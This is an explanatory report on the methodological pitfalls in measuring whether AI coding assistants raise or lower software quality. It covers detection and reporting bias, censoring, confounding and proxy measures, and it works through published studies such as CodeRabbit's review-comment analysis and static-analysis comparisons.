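# Measuring whether AI coding assistance improves software quality: sources of error and their effect on forecasts

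## The claims and the comparison they require

AI coding assistants are programs that write or change software at a person's request. The simplest finish the line a programmer is typing. The most capable are coding agents, which edit files, run code and tests, and complete programming tasks with little step-by-step direction. Vendors, companies that use the tools and academic researchers have all tried to measure whether software made with AI contains fewer mistakes than software people write unaided, and their results contradict each other.

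CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported in *Our new report* (2025) that proposed code changes made with AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as those from humans. But *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, a 2026 analysis posted by swatiahuja1, found that coding agents' changes were less likely than human ones to introduce a bug. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that in June 2026 many of its staff thought Claude's code was roughly on a par with their colleagues'.

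Academic studies also disagree. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' changes were slightly less likely to introduce bugs than human ones. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code after projects had accepted it and found that agents' code needed bug fixes at a higher rate than human code. All of these counts could be accurate, because they measure different things at different points in the code's life and use different comparisons.

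### From commit to bug fix

A program's files make up its codebase, which programmers change in small steps. For example, a hotel-booking site might decide to refund any guest who cancels at least 48 hours before arrival. A developer writes the new rule and saves it as a commit, a set of changes to the codebase. A version-control system, usually Git, keeps every commit along with its author, date and a short message. The developer then sends one or more commits to colleagues as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for them to review. The reviewers read the code and comment on it. Automated tests, which are short programs, run the new code on known cases, such as a cancellation 50 hours before arrival, and check that the result is correct. Once the reviewers are satisfied and the tests pass, someone merges the pull request, which adds its changes to the shared codebase. Some companies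 then release the changes to users within minutes, while others take months.

Suppose the developer forgot about time zones. A guest in Tokyo cancels 50 hours before arriving in Lisbon, but the program calculates about 42 hours and refuses the refund. This is a fault, meaning a mistake in the code, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A reviewer may spot it, but a test will catch it only if someone thought to include a guest in another time zone. Otherwise it stays in the code until a guest complains and a support worker files a bug report. The fault becomes a recorded defect only when someone has found it, reported it and entered it in a record that a study can count. A developer then writes a fix, which is a commit that goes through the same steps, or the team reverts (undoes) the original change.

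AI can take part at any of these points, not only in writing the code. At Anthropic, for instance, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. A count of faults in merged code therefore measures the combined effect of the writer and every check before the merge. Merged code from a weak programmer with a strict reviewer can have fewer faults than unreviewed code from a strong programmer.

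### Kinds of quality

"Quality" covers several properties, and one can improve without the others improving. Correctness means the code does what it should. Security means it resists deliberate misuse. Maintainability means another developer can understand the code and change it later without undue trouble.

A hurried developer might repair the refund rule by pasting a time-zone correction into each of the six places where the site compares dates. This improves correctness, because refunds now come out right, but it worsens maintainability, because the next person who changes the date handling has to find all six places. Correct code can also be insecure. *AI Tools and Software Engineering*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a function that scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method designed for fast checksums. The function works and would pass an ordinary test, but an attacker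 who stole the scrambled passwords could easily recover the originals.

A model can get much better at making code work while the security of its code hardly changes. On SWE-bench, which gives a model a real codebase and bug report and runs the project's own tests on the proposed repair, models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum in two years, as Anthropic recounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that Veracode, a security-testing vendor, had tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that the share of code passing its security tests remained at 56%. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described progress as slow, with Claude and GPT-6 models at the top of the ranking. SWE-bench and Veracode's tests use different tasks, so one score should not be subtracted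 from the other.

Quality can be divided more finely. Bavota (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, identified 87 types of issue, many of them beyond functional bugs, from commits that developers said were repairs to AI code, 299 conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews. The choice of instrument matters even within one kind of quality, and two studies that measured security in different ways got opposite results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found agents' code less likely than human code to contain a "security smell", a pattern that often signals a weakness. The odds ratio was 0.63, where 1 would mean no difference, and the gap came mostly from fewer passwords written directly into the code and fewer commands that execute arbitrary text. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* used Semgrep, a scanner with its own list of risky patterns, and reported 1.14 times as many security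 findings per line in agents' code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many of the findings that the scanner ranks as most severe.

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks. Quality depended on how developers worded their requests, how well they specified the task and how much expertise they had, so a comparison that ignores these factors will partly measure their effects.

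### With AI and without it

A fair comparison is between the faults that the same developer would produce on the same task, in the same project, with AI and without it. One of these outcomes is always counterfactual, because a developer who has written the refund rule with an assistant cannot go back and write it for the first time without one. Every study therefore needs a substitute for the missing outcome, and most disputes about AI code quality are about the choice of substitute.

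People also mean different things by "with AI", and three comparisons in particular get confused.

One comparison is between AI working alone and a human. *Not All Agents Are Equal* compared pull requests from five commercial coding agents with a matched human baseline across 2,807 repositories (the stores in which projects keep their code). Projects reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate, though the result varied by vendor. This comparison is relevant to whether an agent could take over a job from a person. However, people have often given the agent its instructions and may have corrected the result, so the AI may not have worked entirely alone.

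Another comparison is between developers who use AI and developers who do not. A manager needs this comparison before buying licences. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, some developers wrote code with AI assistants and some without, and other developers then extended that code without AI. The trial found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was quicker or slower to extend. The first developer's skill in Java, the language used in the trial, affected the quality of the final code more than the use of AI did.

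The last comparison is of a whole firm before and after it adopts the tools. Hiring, review queues and the choice of projects all affect the result. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, in which developers produced significantly more code with agents but the firms did not ship more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise found that large gains on single tasks had only partly turned into software that people release and use.

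A tool can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another, so an engineer who praises it and a support desk that complains about it may both be right. Suppose AI cuts the faults in each change by 20%, and the firm then merges twice as many changes. The firm now has 60% more faults in total (0.8 × 2 = 1.6).

### Why two groups of code differ

A little notation shows what goes wrong when a study simply compares code made with AI to other code. For any task, let F₁ be the number of faults the code would contain with AI and F₀ the number without. The effect of AI on that task is F₁ − F₀. A study sees F₁ for the tasks on which people used AI and F₀ for the rest, and the difference between the two averages splits into two parts:

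(average F₁ of AI tasks − average F₀ of other tasks) = (average F₁ of AI tasks − average F₀ of AI tasks) + (average F₀ of AI tasks − average F₀ of other tasks)

A raw comparison measures the sum of the two brackets on the right. The first is the effect of AI on the tasks where people used it, and the second is the gap that would have existed if nobody had used AI.

Confounding can make the second bracket differ from zero. It occurs when a third factor, such as task difficulty, affects both the use of AI and the outcome. Suppose that AI has no effect on faults, and that 10% of easy changes and 30% of hard changes contain one. If developers use AI mostly for easy work, so that 75% of AI changes are easy compared with 50% of other changes, then 15% of AI changes and 20% of the others will contain a fault. AI will appear to cut faults by a quarter. If developers had instead used AI mostly for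 hard work, it would have appeared harmful. Researchers try to correct for confounders by comparing similar cases, but the result depends on which confounders they think of. *AI Tools and Software Engineering* describes an older dispute over whether some programming languages lead to better code, in which Furia and colleagues showed that one dataset could support opposite conclusions, depending on what the analyst controlled for.

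Comparisons over time have the same weakness. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* gives the example of a company that starts using AI in January and ships faster by June. In between, it also hired twelve engineers, rebuilt its testing pipeline and changed its cloud provider. Without a similar group that did not adopt AI, no one can tell which of these changes made shipping faster.

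A selection effect arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Developers who volunteer to try a new tool tend to be more willing to experiment, and may already be better programmers. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites a two-year study by Stray and colleagues of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, at a large IT organisation. The developers who used Copilot had been more active than the non-users even before it was introduced. Anyone who compared the two groups only afterwards would have attributed that difference to Copilot.

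Randomisation deals with both problems. If the booking company lists 200 tasks and tosses a coin for each to decide whether the developer may use AI, hard tasks fall about equally on both sides, and so do factors nobody thought to measure. The second bracket is then zero on average. Randomisation does not make the 200 tasks typical of other companies, or this year's tool typical of next year's. For example, *Echoes of AI* leaves open how its findings carry over from the earlier assistants its participants used to coding agents.

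Chance affects the results of even a randomised trial, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. If they repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* reports that agents' code received bug fixes at 1.51 times the rate of human code, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.16. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The estimate for reverts is nearly as high, at 1.42, but its interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54. Projects might therefore revert agents' code little more than half as often as human code, or three and a half times as often. Confidence intervals also don't account for confounding, so a study of a million badly matched commits would give a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

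### From fault to forecast

Between a mistake in the code and a published claim about AI there are several steps, and error can enter at each. The time-zone fault would have to pass through all of them:

1. Fault: a developer or an agent writes the mistake into the refund rule.
2. Detection: a reviewer, a test or an angry guest notices it, or nobody does.
3. Report: whoever noticed it enters it in a record. A reviewer who mentions it across the desk leaves nothing to count.
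4. Attribution: a researcher works out which commit caused the trouble, and whether AI or a person wrote that commit.
5. Denominator: the researcher divides the recorded defects by an amount of code or work, such as 1,000 lines or one pull request. The result is the defect density.
6. Comparison: the researcher sets the defect density of AI code against that of other code, which may come from other tasks, developers and projects.
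7. Forecast: somebody feeds the result, or an assumption in its place, into an estimate of what AI will do next.

Many studies use proxy measures, such as review comments, failed tests or rewritten lines, instead of counting defects. Researchers then don't have to wait for users to report problems, but this adds uncertainty about how closely the proxy tracks actual defects.

Code quality matters to forecasters of AI research. Kwa (2026), for example, infers from an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total useful output. This assumes that each line is as good as a line from before 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers until it reaches the level of an "Automated Coder" (AI for which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop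 using AI for coding). If the measured speed-up doesn't account for extra faults, the forecast date for the Automated Coder will be too early.

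## How faults become recorded defects

A study can count only the faults that somebody has found and written down. For any body of code:

recorded defects = faults × probability of detection × probability of reporting

Both probabilities refer to the period of the study, and the second applies only to faults that someone has noticed. If some code contains 10 faults, reviewers and users notice 8 of them, and 6 of those reach the bug tracker, the study counts 10 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 6 defects. Dividing the equation for AI code by the equation for human code gives:

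observed ratio = true ratio × ratio of detection probabilities × ratio of reporting probabilities

Suppose human code has 10 faults per 1,000 lines and AI code has 12. People find 60% of the faults in the human code and 45% of those in the AI code, and they report everything they find. The records then contain 6.0 defects per 1,000 lines for human code and 5.4 for AI code. The AI code has 20% more faults but 10% fewer recorded defects (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). With these fault counts, AI code has fewer recorded defects whenever its faults are less than 83% as likely to be found as those in human code.

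Neither probability can be estimated from the records alone, because they omit faults that nobody found. There is some reason to expect the two to differ, though. Of the 20 people Bavota's team interviewed, 19 said that AI tools produce subtle bugs, which are hard to spot by reading because the code around them is valid. These are impressions rather than measurements, but if they are right, people find a smaller share of the faults in AI code, and defect counts make that code look better than it is.

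### Time of exposure

Faults take time to surface. Suppose every remaining fault has the same chance of discovery each month, and the average wait is a year. The share found t months after release is then 1 − exp(−t/12), which is 86% after 24 months but only 39% after 6. A company that compares human code released two years ago with equally good agent code released six months ago will therefore count about 55% fewer defects in the agent code. AI code is usually the newer of the two, so this error usually favours AI.

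Bugs often go unreported until after the next version is released. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) examined such bugs in 20 open-source Apache projects. In the median version, 33% of the new bugs were reported that late, and 18.9% of the bugs reported against a version came from an earlier one. A team that started using AI between two versions would therefore attribute some faults in its older, human-written code to the new code and miss some of the new faults.

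The wait can also be much longer than a release or two. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, studied the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using Claude models to analyze the data. Kernel developers usually tag a bug fix with the commit it repairs, so Beale could count how often fixes themselves needed fixing. Every 100 fixes from 2018 to 2023 led to 5.2 further fixes within 180 days, 7.6 within two years and 8.4 within three. A 180-day study would miss about a third of the repairs that a two-year study catches. The total kept growing roughly with the logarithm of time, so there was no date by which it was complete. *PROBE* (2026) fitted an exponential curve to the timing of bug fixes in 17 repositories, but could not tell whether more fixes were still to come, because a curve that ended with the study period fitted just as well.

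The simplest remedy is to follow all code for the same length of time, for example by counting only bug fixes within 90 days of each merge and leaving out code merged in the last 90 days. Researchers often choose short windows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for follow-up fixes within 7 and 14 days, and the studies compared in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed code for between three days and about a year. Equal windows give a fair comparison only if faults surface at the same speed in human and AI code. If faults take an average of 12 months to surface in human code and 18 months in AI code, a six-month window catches 39% of the human faults and 28% of the AI faults, so AI code with just as many faults appears to have 28% fewer.

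Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, can use data from pull requests observed for different lengths of time. If a pull request has needed no bug fix by the end of the study, the researcher knows only that the first fix, if there ever is one, comes later. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) explains that survival analysis naturally handles such data, which are called right-censored. Suppose a study includes 100 pull requests, half of them 24 months old and half 6 months old. In their first six months, 10 of the 100 need a fix, five from each half. After that, only the older half is still under observation, and 9 of its remaining 45 need a fix over the next 18 months. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares that needed no fix in each period, 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and so estimates that 28% of pull requests need a fix within two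 years, compared with a raw count of 19 out of 100.

Researchers often compare two groups using Cox regression, which estimates a hazard ratio. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* used it for bug fixes. A ratio of 1.5 means that, among code of the same age that has not yet needed a fix, AI code is 1.5 times as likely as human code to need one at any given moment.

These methods can also mistakenly count time after a line has ceased to exist. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) gives the example of a line that someone rewrites in its second year, in a repository that researchers observe for ten years. After the rewrite, nobody can delete the original line or find a bug in it. If the analysis still treats the line as under observation for the other eight years, it appears to survive those years without a bug. Epidemiologists call this immortal time. If developers rewrite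 AI code more often than human code, the same mistake would make AI code look safer.

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by analysing the same 854,139 lines of agent and human code in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. But lines in one repository often change together, and once they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, as many as they got by shuffling the labels at random. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly every choice. However, developers also change correct code, for instance to add a feature, and a line that lasts may still have faults.

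### What changes detection

Neither remedy helps if people inspect one kind of code more closely than the other. AI can increase a team's code output faster than the team can add reviewers. If a team merges twice as much code and spends the same hours on review, each line gets half as much review time on average. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code.

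In Beale's data, fixes to kernel code more than six months old tripled, from 4,498 in April–September 2025 to 13,562 in the same months of 2026, while the number of reviewers rose by half. Each reviewer reviewed about 70% more, so the share of fixes with a recorded review fell only from 54% to 49%. The share with a recorded test fell from 11.8% to 6.9%. Developers may also skip their own checks. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an article from the security consultancy SRLabs, cites a survey in which only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it.

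Weaker review can make AI code look either better or worse, depending on which record a study counts. Suppose a change contains 10 faults, and users later report 60% of the faults that reviewers miss. If careful reviewers catch 5, users will report 3. If hurried reviewers catch only 3 in the same change, users will report 4.2. A study of review comments would therefore find 40% fewer defects after the hurried review, and a study of users' bug reports would find 40% more.

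*Between the Commits* (2026) points out that the usual measures of AI error rates cannot capture a mistake that someone catches and fixes before committing the code. For example, an agent that runs its tests and repairs three mistakes before committing records only one clean commit, while a person who commits first and then repairs the same mistakes also records the bug fixes.

Tests are less useful if the AI that wrote the code also wrote them. If an agent leaves time zones out of the refund rule, it will probably leave them out of the tests too, and every test will pass. Suppose independent tests catch 60% of faults, and a third of an agent's faults come from misunderstanding the request. Tests based on the same misunderstanding catch none of that third, so the detection rate falls to 40%. Interviews by Bavota's team give this worry some support. Several interviewees said AI-written tests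 saved a lot of work, but some said the tests were naive or missed what they should have covered, and one said they got much worse as the code became more complex. Most of the testing problems the team found in commits and conversations were tests that expected the wrong result.

The number of recorded defects also depends on how much the code is used. Thousands of guests might run the refund rule every day, while one accountant runs the year-end export each January. A fault in the refund rule will surface first even if the export has five times as many faults. Herraiz (2011) called this popularity bias, and noted that in open-source software more recorded bugs may go with higher quality. A tool with three users will generate few bug reports, however bad it is, so the bias could make AI-assisted code look better wherever people use AI mainly for code with few users. Anthropic, for example,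 mentions exploratory tools that its staff would not have built without Claude.

AI reviewers have the opposite effect, because they find faults that people had missed for years. Beale found that Linux code of a given age received fixes at a nearly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times that rate, after adjustment for better record-keeping. The code in an old commit does not change, so the more plausible explanation is that people were finding more of the faults already there, although later changes to surrounding code can occasionally make a harmless mistake harmful. Contributors with no earlier work on the kernel made 3,149 of these fixes in that quarter, up from 258 in the last quarter of 2025, and 30% of all the fixes carried a declaration of AI help. Beale considers this strong circumstantial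 evidence that AI caused the rise, but not proof.

Better detection can raise the count of recorded defects even as quality improves. Suppose a team's code used to have 10 faults per 1,000 lines, and the team found 4 of them. With AI tools for both writing and review, the code has 8 faults per 1,000 lines and the team finds 6. Recorded defects rise by 50%, even though the code starts with fewer faults and the number left undiscovered falls from 6 to 2.

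The kernel figures also show how a shift in developers' attention could distort a comparison of old code with new. Fixes to commits more than five years old rose from about 250 a month to about 1,400, while fixes to commits less than 180 days old stayed at 400–600. Ordinary bug fixes from 2025 received 3.9 further fixes per 100 within 90 days, but those from May to August 2026 received only 2.2. The newer fixes may be better or simpler, different people may be writing them, or developers may be too busy with old code to notice their faults. If the last explanation is right, Beale expects the missing repairs to appear within one to two years.

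*PROBE* found that coding agents detect different bugs from those that maintainers fix. A bug tracker filled by AI reviewers will therefore contain a different mix of faults from one filled by users and maintainers, even if both contain the same number.

### Anthropic's retrospective review

Anthropic used its automated Claude reviewer to examine the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs before they reached users. All of the bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so the result is good evidence that the reviewer can catch serious mistakes that skilled engineers miss.

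This result concerns only the probability of detection, so it doesn't show whether Claude writes better or worse code than those engineers. If the reviewer does as well on future code and people act on its warnings, two-thirds of such bugs will still get through. Code with 50% more such bugs would then cause about the same number of incidents as before (1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1). The sample also covers only bugs that did enough damage to count as incidents. The reviewer might do better or worse on less noticeable faults, such as a wrong figure in a report that few people read.

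Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, and a reviewer's value depends heavily on them. Suppose 30 of 10,000 changes contain a bug that would cause an incident, and the reviewer catches 10. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the changes without such a bug, about one warning in 50 will be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about one in six will be. An engineer with 50 warnings to read may dismiss the important one with the rest, even if it is easy to pick out after an incident.

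SRLabs reports that nearly all the AI output in its security audits still needs an expert to check it. It also says that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 to reduce the number of poor ones. False alarms can lead to fixes. In another SRLabs example, a commentator thought the developers of OpenSC, a smart-card library, had changed some code to stop automated warnings, not necessarily because they believed the change made it safer. A study that counted this change as a bug fix might record a defect where there was no fault.

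### Errors in bug records

The basic equation therefore needs another term, for records that do not correspond to any fault. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) measured how common these are by examining 7,401 resolved issue reports from five open-source Java projects. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as a feature request or a correction to the documentation. As a result, 39% of the files that a standard method would have marked as defective had never had a bug. Only 2.3% of the reports filed as improvement requests were really bugs. The authors suspect that users tend to call any disappointment a bug, that many trackers select "bug" by default, and that developers seldom correct the label once they have solved the problem.

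False records leave the ratio between AI and human defect counts correct if they make up the same share of both totals, but move it towards 1 if they add the same number to each. For example, true counts of 9 and 6 give a ratio of 1.5, but adding three false records to each gives 12 and 9, a ratio of 1.33. If developers use AI mainly to build new features, which attract more requests for changes, AI code will have more of the false records.

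Researchers can reduce this error by reading a sample of the reports, or by accepting a bug only if a test reproduces it. Simple keyword searches are unreliable. Rahman and colleagues had people label 618 modifications by purpose, such as fixing a bug, and then tested automatic methods against those labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, keyword rules scored 0.38 and language models 0.69 to 0.72. People appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code only when keyword rules were used to classify the modifications.

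Some genuine bugs are also missing from the data. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, note that researchers often have to guess which reports are about bugs and which code each report concerns. Researchers usually search commit messages for the number of a bug report, which works only if a developer included it. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, could link 686 of 1,383 fixed bugs to a commit in the Apache web server project, but only 8% in the office suite OpenOffice.

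The links were not a random sample either. The team could link a smaller share of severe bugs than of minor ones, although it had expected developers to document severe bugs more carefully. In Apache, it could link 63% of the minor bugs but only 15% of the "blockers", the most severe category, and the trend was similar in two other large projects. Suppose human code has 10 minor bugs and 2 blockers, while AI code has 7 minor bugs and 5 blockers. At Apache's rates, a study would count 6.6 defects in the human code and about 5.2 in the AI code. The AI code would appear to have 22% fewer defects, even though each has 12 bugs and the AI code has more blockers.

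More experienced developers also linked their fixes more often. In Eclipse, a programming environment, the developer who closed the typical linked bug had 457 earlier fixes, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs. Bird and colleagues warn that such data could lead researchers to conclude that experienced developers make more mistakes, when they only keep better records. AI code could likewise appear to have more defects if the teams that use it document their fixes more thoroughly. In the Linux kernel, the share of bug fixes with a tag naming the faulty commit rose from 81% to 93% in about a year, which alone would raise recorded defects by about 15%.

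How much this bias matters depends on how the data are used. *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (Herraiz, 2012) reports preliminary results in which the bias had a negligible effect on some models that predict where defects will occur. Those models only classified code as defective or not, whereas a comparison of AI and human code depends on defect counts. Even complete links would not make the records accurate. *The Secret Life of Bugs* (Wilson, 2021) recounts a study by Aranda and Venolia, who compared the electronic records of ten Microsoft bugs with interviews of 26 people and found the records deeply unreliable.

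### Bugs that developers blame on AI

Bavota's catalogue of 87 types of issue depends on especially selective reporting. The team searched public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages that mentioned a fix, a problem, a cause and an AI tool close together. They found 914 matches, of which 715 remained after they excluded duplicates and commits that were no longer accessible. Of those, 485 were false matches, such as fixes for problems that an AI reviewer had reported. That left 230 commits in which developers were clearly repairing AI code. In one, Copilot had updated a software library but invented the checksum that verifies the download, so the program would have rejected the correct file. In another, it "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason".

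The team found 51 types of issue in the commits, 25 more in conversations where ChatGPT apologised for a mistake, and 11 more in the interviews. New types became steadily rarer, from one for every 6 commits in the first 100 to one for every 36 in the last 614. They also checked 60 conversations that their filters had excluded, and found many mistakes but no new types. The catalogue is therefore probably a good guide to the kinds of fault that people notice in AI code, and a reviewer could use it as a checklist.

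A count of 230 fix commits that mention AI cannot give a fault rate, because nobody knows how many AI faults developers fixed without mentioning AI, or how much AI code needed no fix. It also has no human baseline, since developers seldom write in a commit message that a bug arose because someone worked without AI. The true number of fixes to AI faults could be as low as 230 if developers always named the tool, or in the millions if they named it once in ten thousand fixes.

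Even the proportions within the catalogue depend on where the team looked. Functional errors make up 38.8% of its examples, but that is a share of the problems people mentioned, not of all faults in AI code. Cases in which the AI chose a fundamentally wrong approach appeared 54 times in the conversations and only 7 times in the commits. The team attributes this difference to developers rarely committing code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Maintainability problems account for only 11.8% of the examples but came up in 19 of the 20 interviews.

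## Measures that stand in for defects

Because recorded defects are slow to accumulate and incomplete, many studies count reviewers' comments, scanners' warnings, failed tests or rewritten lines instead. These proxy measures depend on more than the number of faults:

proxy count = faults × signals per fault + false signals

Suppose a human pull request of 100 lines and an AI pull request of 250 lines each contain two faults. A reviewer notices both faults in each but also leaves one mistaken comment per 50 lines, so the human pull request gets four comments and the AI one gets seven. Judged by the number of comments, the AI work appears 75% worse, although it has the same number of faults.

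### Review comments

The figure people quote most often against AI code comes from review comments. In December 2025, CodeRabbit compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that didn't. An automated review found 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, a ratio of 1.68. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group and readability issues were more than three times as common, but the human group had more spelling mistakes.

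Chance does not explain the gap. CodeRabbit calculated its confidence intervals from a Poisson model, which assumes that issues fall on pull requests at random. Under that model, the published averages give an interval of about 1.56 to 1.80 for the ratio. But the issues were more clustered than the model assumes. The top tenth of AI pull requests had about 26 or more issues each, whereas a Poisson model with the same average would put that threshold at about 15. Allowing for the clustering widens the interval to roughly 1.4 to 2.0, which is still well above 1.

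However, an issue in this study is anything that an automated reviewer flagged, whether or not it is a fault. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers in 239 GitHub projects answered CodeRabbit's comments up to September 2025. Of the 31,073 comments that got a reply, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest started a discussion. Developers dismissed as invalid 35.8% of the comments about how the code functions, meaning that the problem did not exist or the comment was redundant or out of scope. These figures may understate how often developers agreed with the tool, because more than 90% of its comments on specific lines got no reply, and a developer who agrees with a comment may simply change the code.

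Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), from another company that sells an AI reviewer, also counts a suggestion as accepted if the flagged lines changed in a later commit, even when the developer gave no explicit feedback. The lines changed after 33% of 180,739 suggestions, though some will have changed for other reasons.

If false alarms make up the same share of comments on AI code and human code, they don't change the ratio of 1.68. The gap would disappear if comments on AI code were only 60% as likely to be right as comments on human code. The data from Kodus suggest the opposite, since developers acted on 42% of suggestions about AI code and 31% of those about human code. The suggestions about AI code may have been better, or developers with a coding agent may find any suggestion easier to act on because they can hand it to the agent.

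CodeRabbit's severity labels are harder to believe. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, the study counted 341 critical issues per 100 AI pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. The average human pull request would then contain 2.4 critical issues, and about three-quarters of the issues the reviewer flagged in human code would be critical or major. Few open-source projects would work if they had that many critical issues in the usual sense of the word.

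The study also reported counts per pull request without adjusting for length. In the Kodus data, the median AI pull request changed 275 lines and the median human one 107. The AI pull requests drew 1.6 times as many findings but were 2.6 times as long, so they drew roughly 40% fewer findings per line. This estimate is crude because it divides average findings by median lengths. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were more than 1.7 times as long as the human ones, they also had fewer issues per line.

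The mix of findings also matters. Kodus headlines its results "AI writes 1.6× more bugs than humans", but it classed 95 findings per 100 AI pull requests as bugs, compared with 72 per 100 human ones, a ratio of 1.3. Breaches of the teams' own rules accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in total findings. The most widely adopted of these rules is that each pull request have a clear title.

Both companies benefit if customers believe that AI code needs more review, and CodeRabbit's post about the study ends by inviting readers to try its product. This does not make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely any choice that enlarges the gap, including CodeRabbit's choice to call the findings "defects" in its press release.

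Automated review can also err in favour of AI code. If the model that reviews the code resembles the one that wrote it, both may misread a request in the same way. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, note that review agents often check code from the same provider. They also found that, for 12 of 13 review agents, fewer than 60% of comments on average were useful. That estimate is weak because they identified useful comments partly by searching for keywords about problems such as crashes and security flaws, and looked only at 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging.

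### One dataset, many articles

A reader searching for evidence on AI code quality will repeatedly find CodeRabbit's analysis of 470 pull requests. Lenz's fact-check *AI-generated code contains fewer bugs than human-written code* (31 March 2026) rated the claim in its title false. Nine of its twelve sources counted against the claim, and eight of those nine, including the company's own post, used CodeRabbit's numbers. The ninth included a statistic about rising incidents that CodeRabbit's post had also quoted from another report.

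Some articles misreported CodeRabbit's results. One described the 470 pull requests as 470 repositories and the issues as bugs. Another reported "1.7x higher defect density" in production, although CodeRabbit had not adjusted for code length or followed the code into production. A third reported that AI code has 2.74 times as many security vulnerabilities, but in CodeRabbit's post that was the upper end of a range, and the overall figure for security was about 1.5.

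Lenz warned that much of the evidence came from this single analysis, but its summary cited CodeRabbit, TechRadar and Stack Overflow as independent confirmation of one another. The three sources count as one observation, and the strength of the case against AI code depends on studies that collected their own data.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools scan code for suspect patterns without running it. They are automated and apply the same rules to every author, so researchers can use them on far more code than people could review. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) started with 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from public GitHub projects. They gave three models the written description of each function, and each model wrote its own version. They then used Pylint (for Python) and PMD (for Java) to find general defects, and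 Semgrep to find security weaknesses.

| Author | Python functions with a defect warning | Java functions with a defect warning | Python functions with a security warning | Java functions with a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 34% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 35% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-Coder | 62% | 27% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with about seven fewer lines per function on average. Rankings on general defects varied by language, with Qwen-Coder worst in Python and best in Java. In both languages, all three models produced more functions flagged for security weaknesses than the human authors did, although Qwen-Coder's excess in Python was tiny. The AI code also had more of the high-risk weaknesses, such as passwords written into the code and openings for an attacker to run commands.

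A single rule can account for much of such a total. Pylint gave 429,247 warnings about the human-written Python code, and 47% of them were for using a part of the program whose name begins with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal. Developers of large projects often do this deliberately. Qwen-Coder's code had 1.3 times as many warnings as the human code with this rule included and 2.1 times as many without it. ChatGPT's ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.78 when the rule is excluded.

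Empty answers also distort the comparison. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python requests, and a scanner finds no defects in an empty function. Excluding the empty answers raises the share of DeepSeek-Coder's functions with a defect warning from 61% to about 65%.

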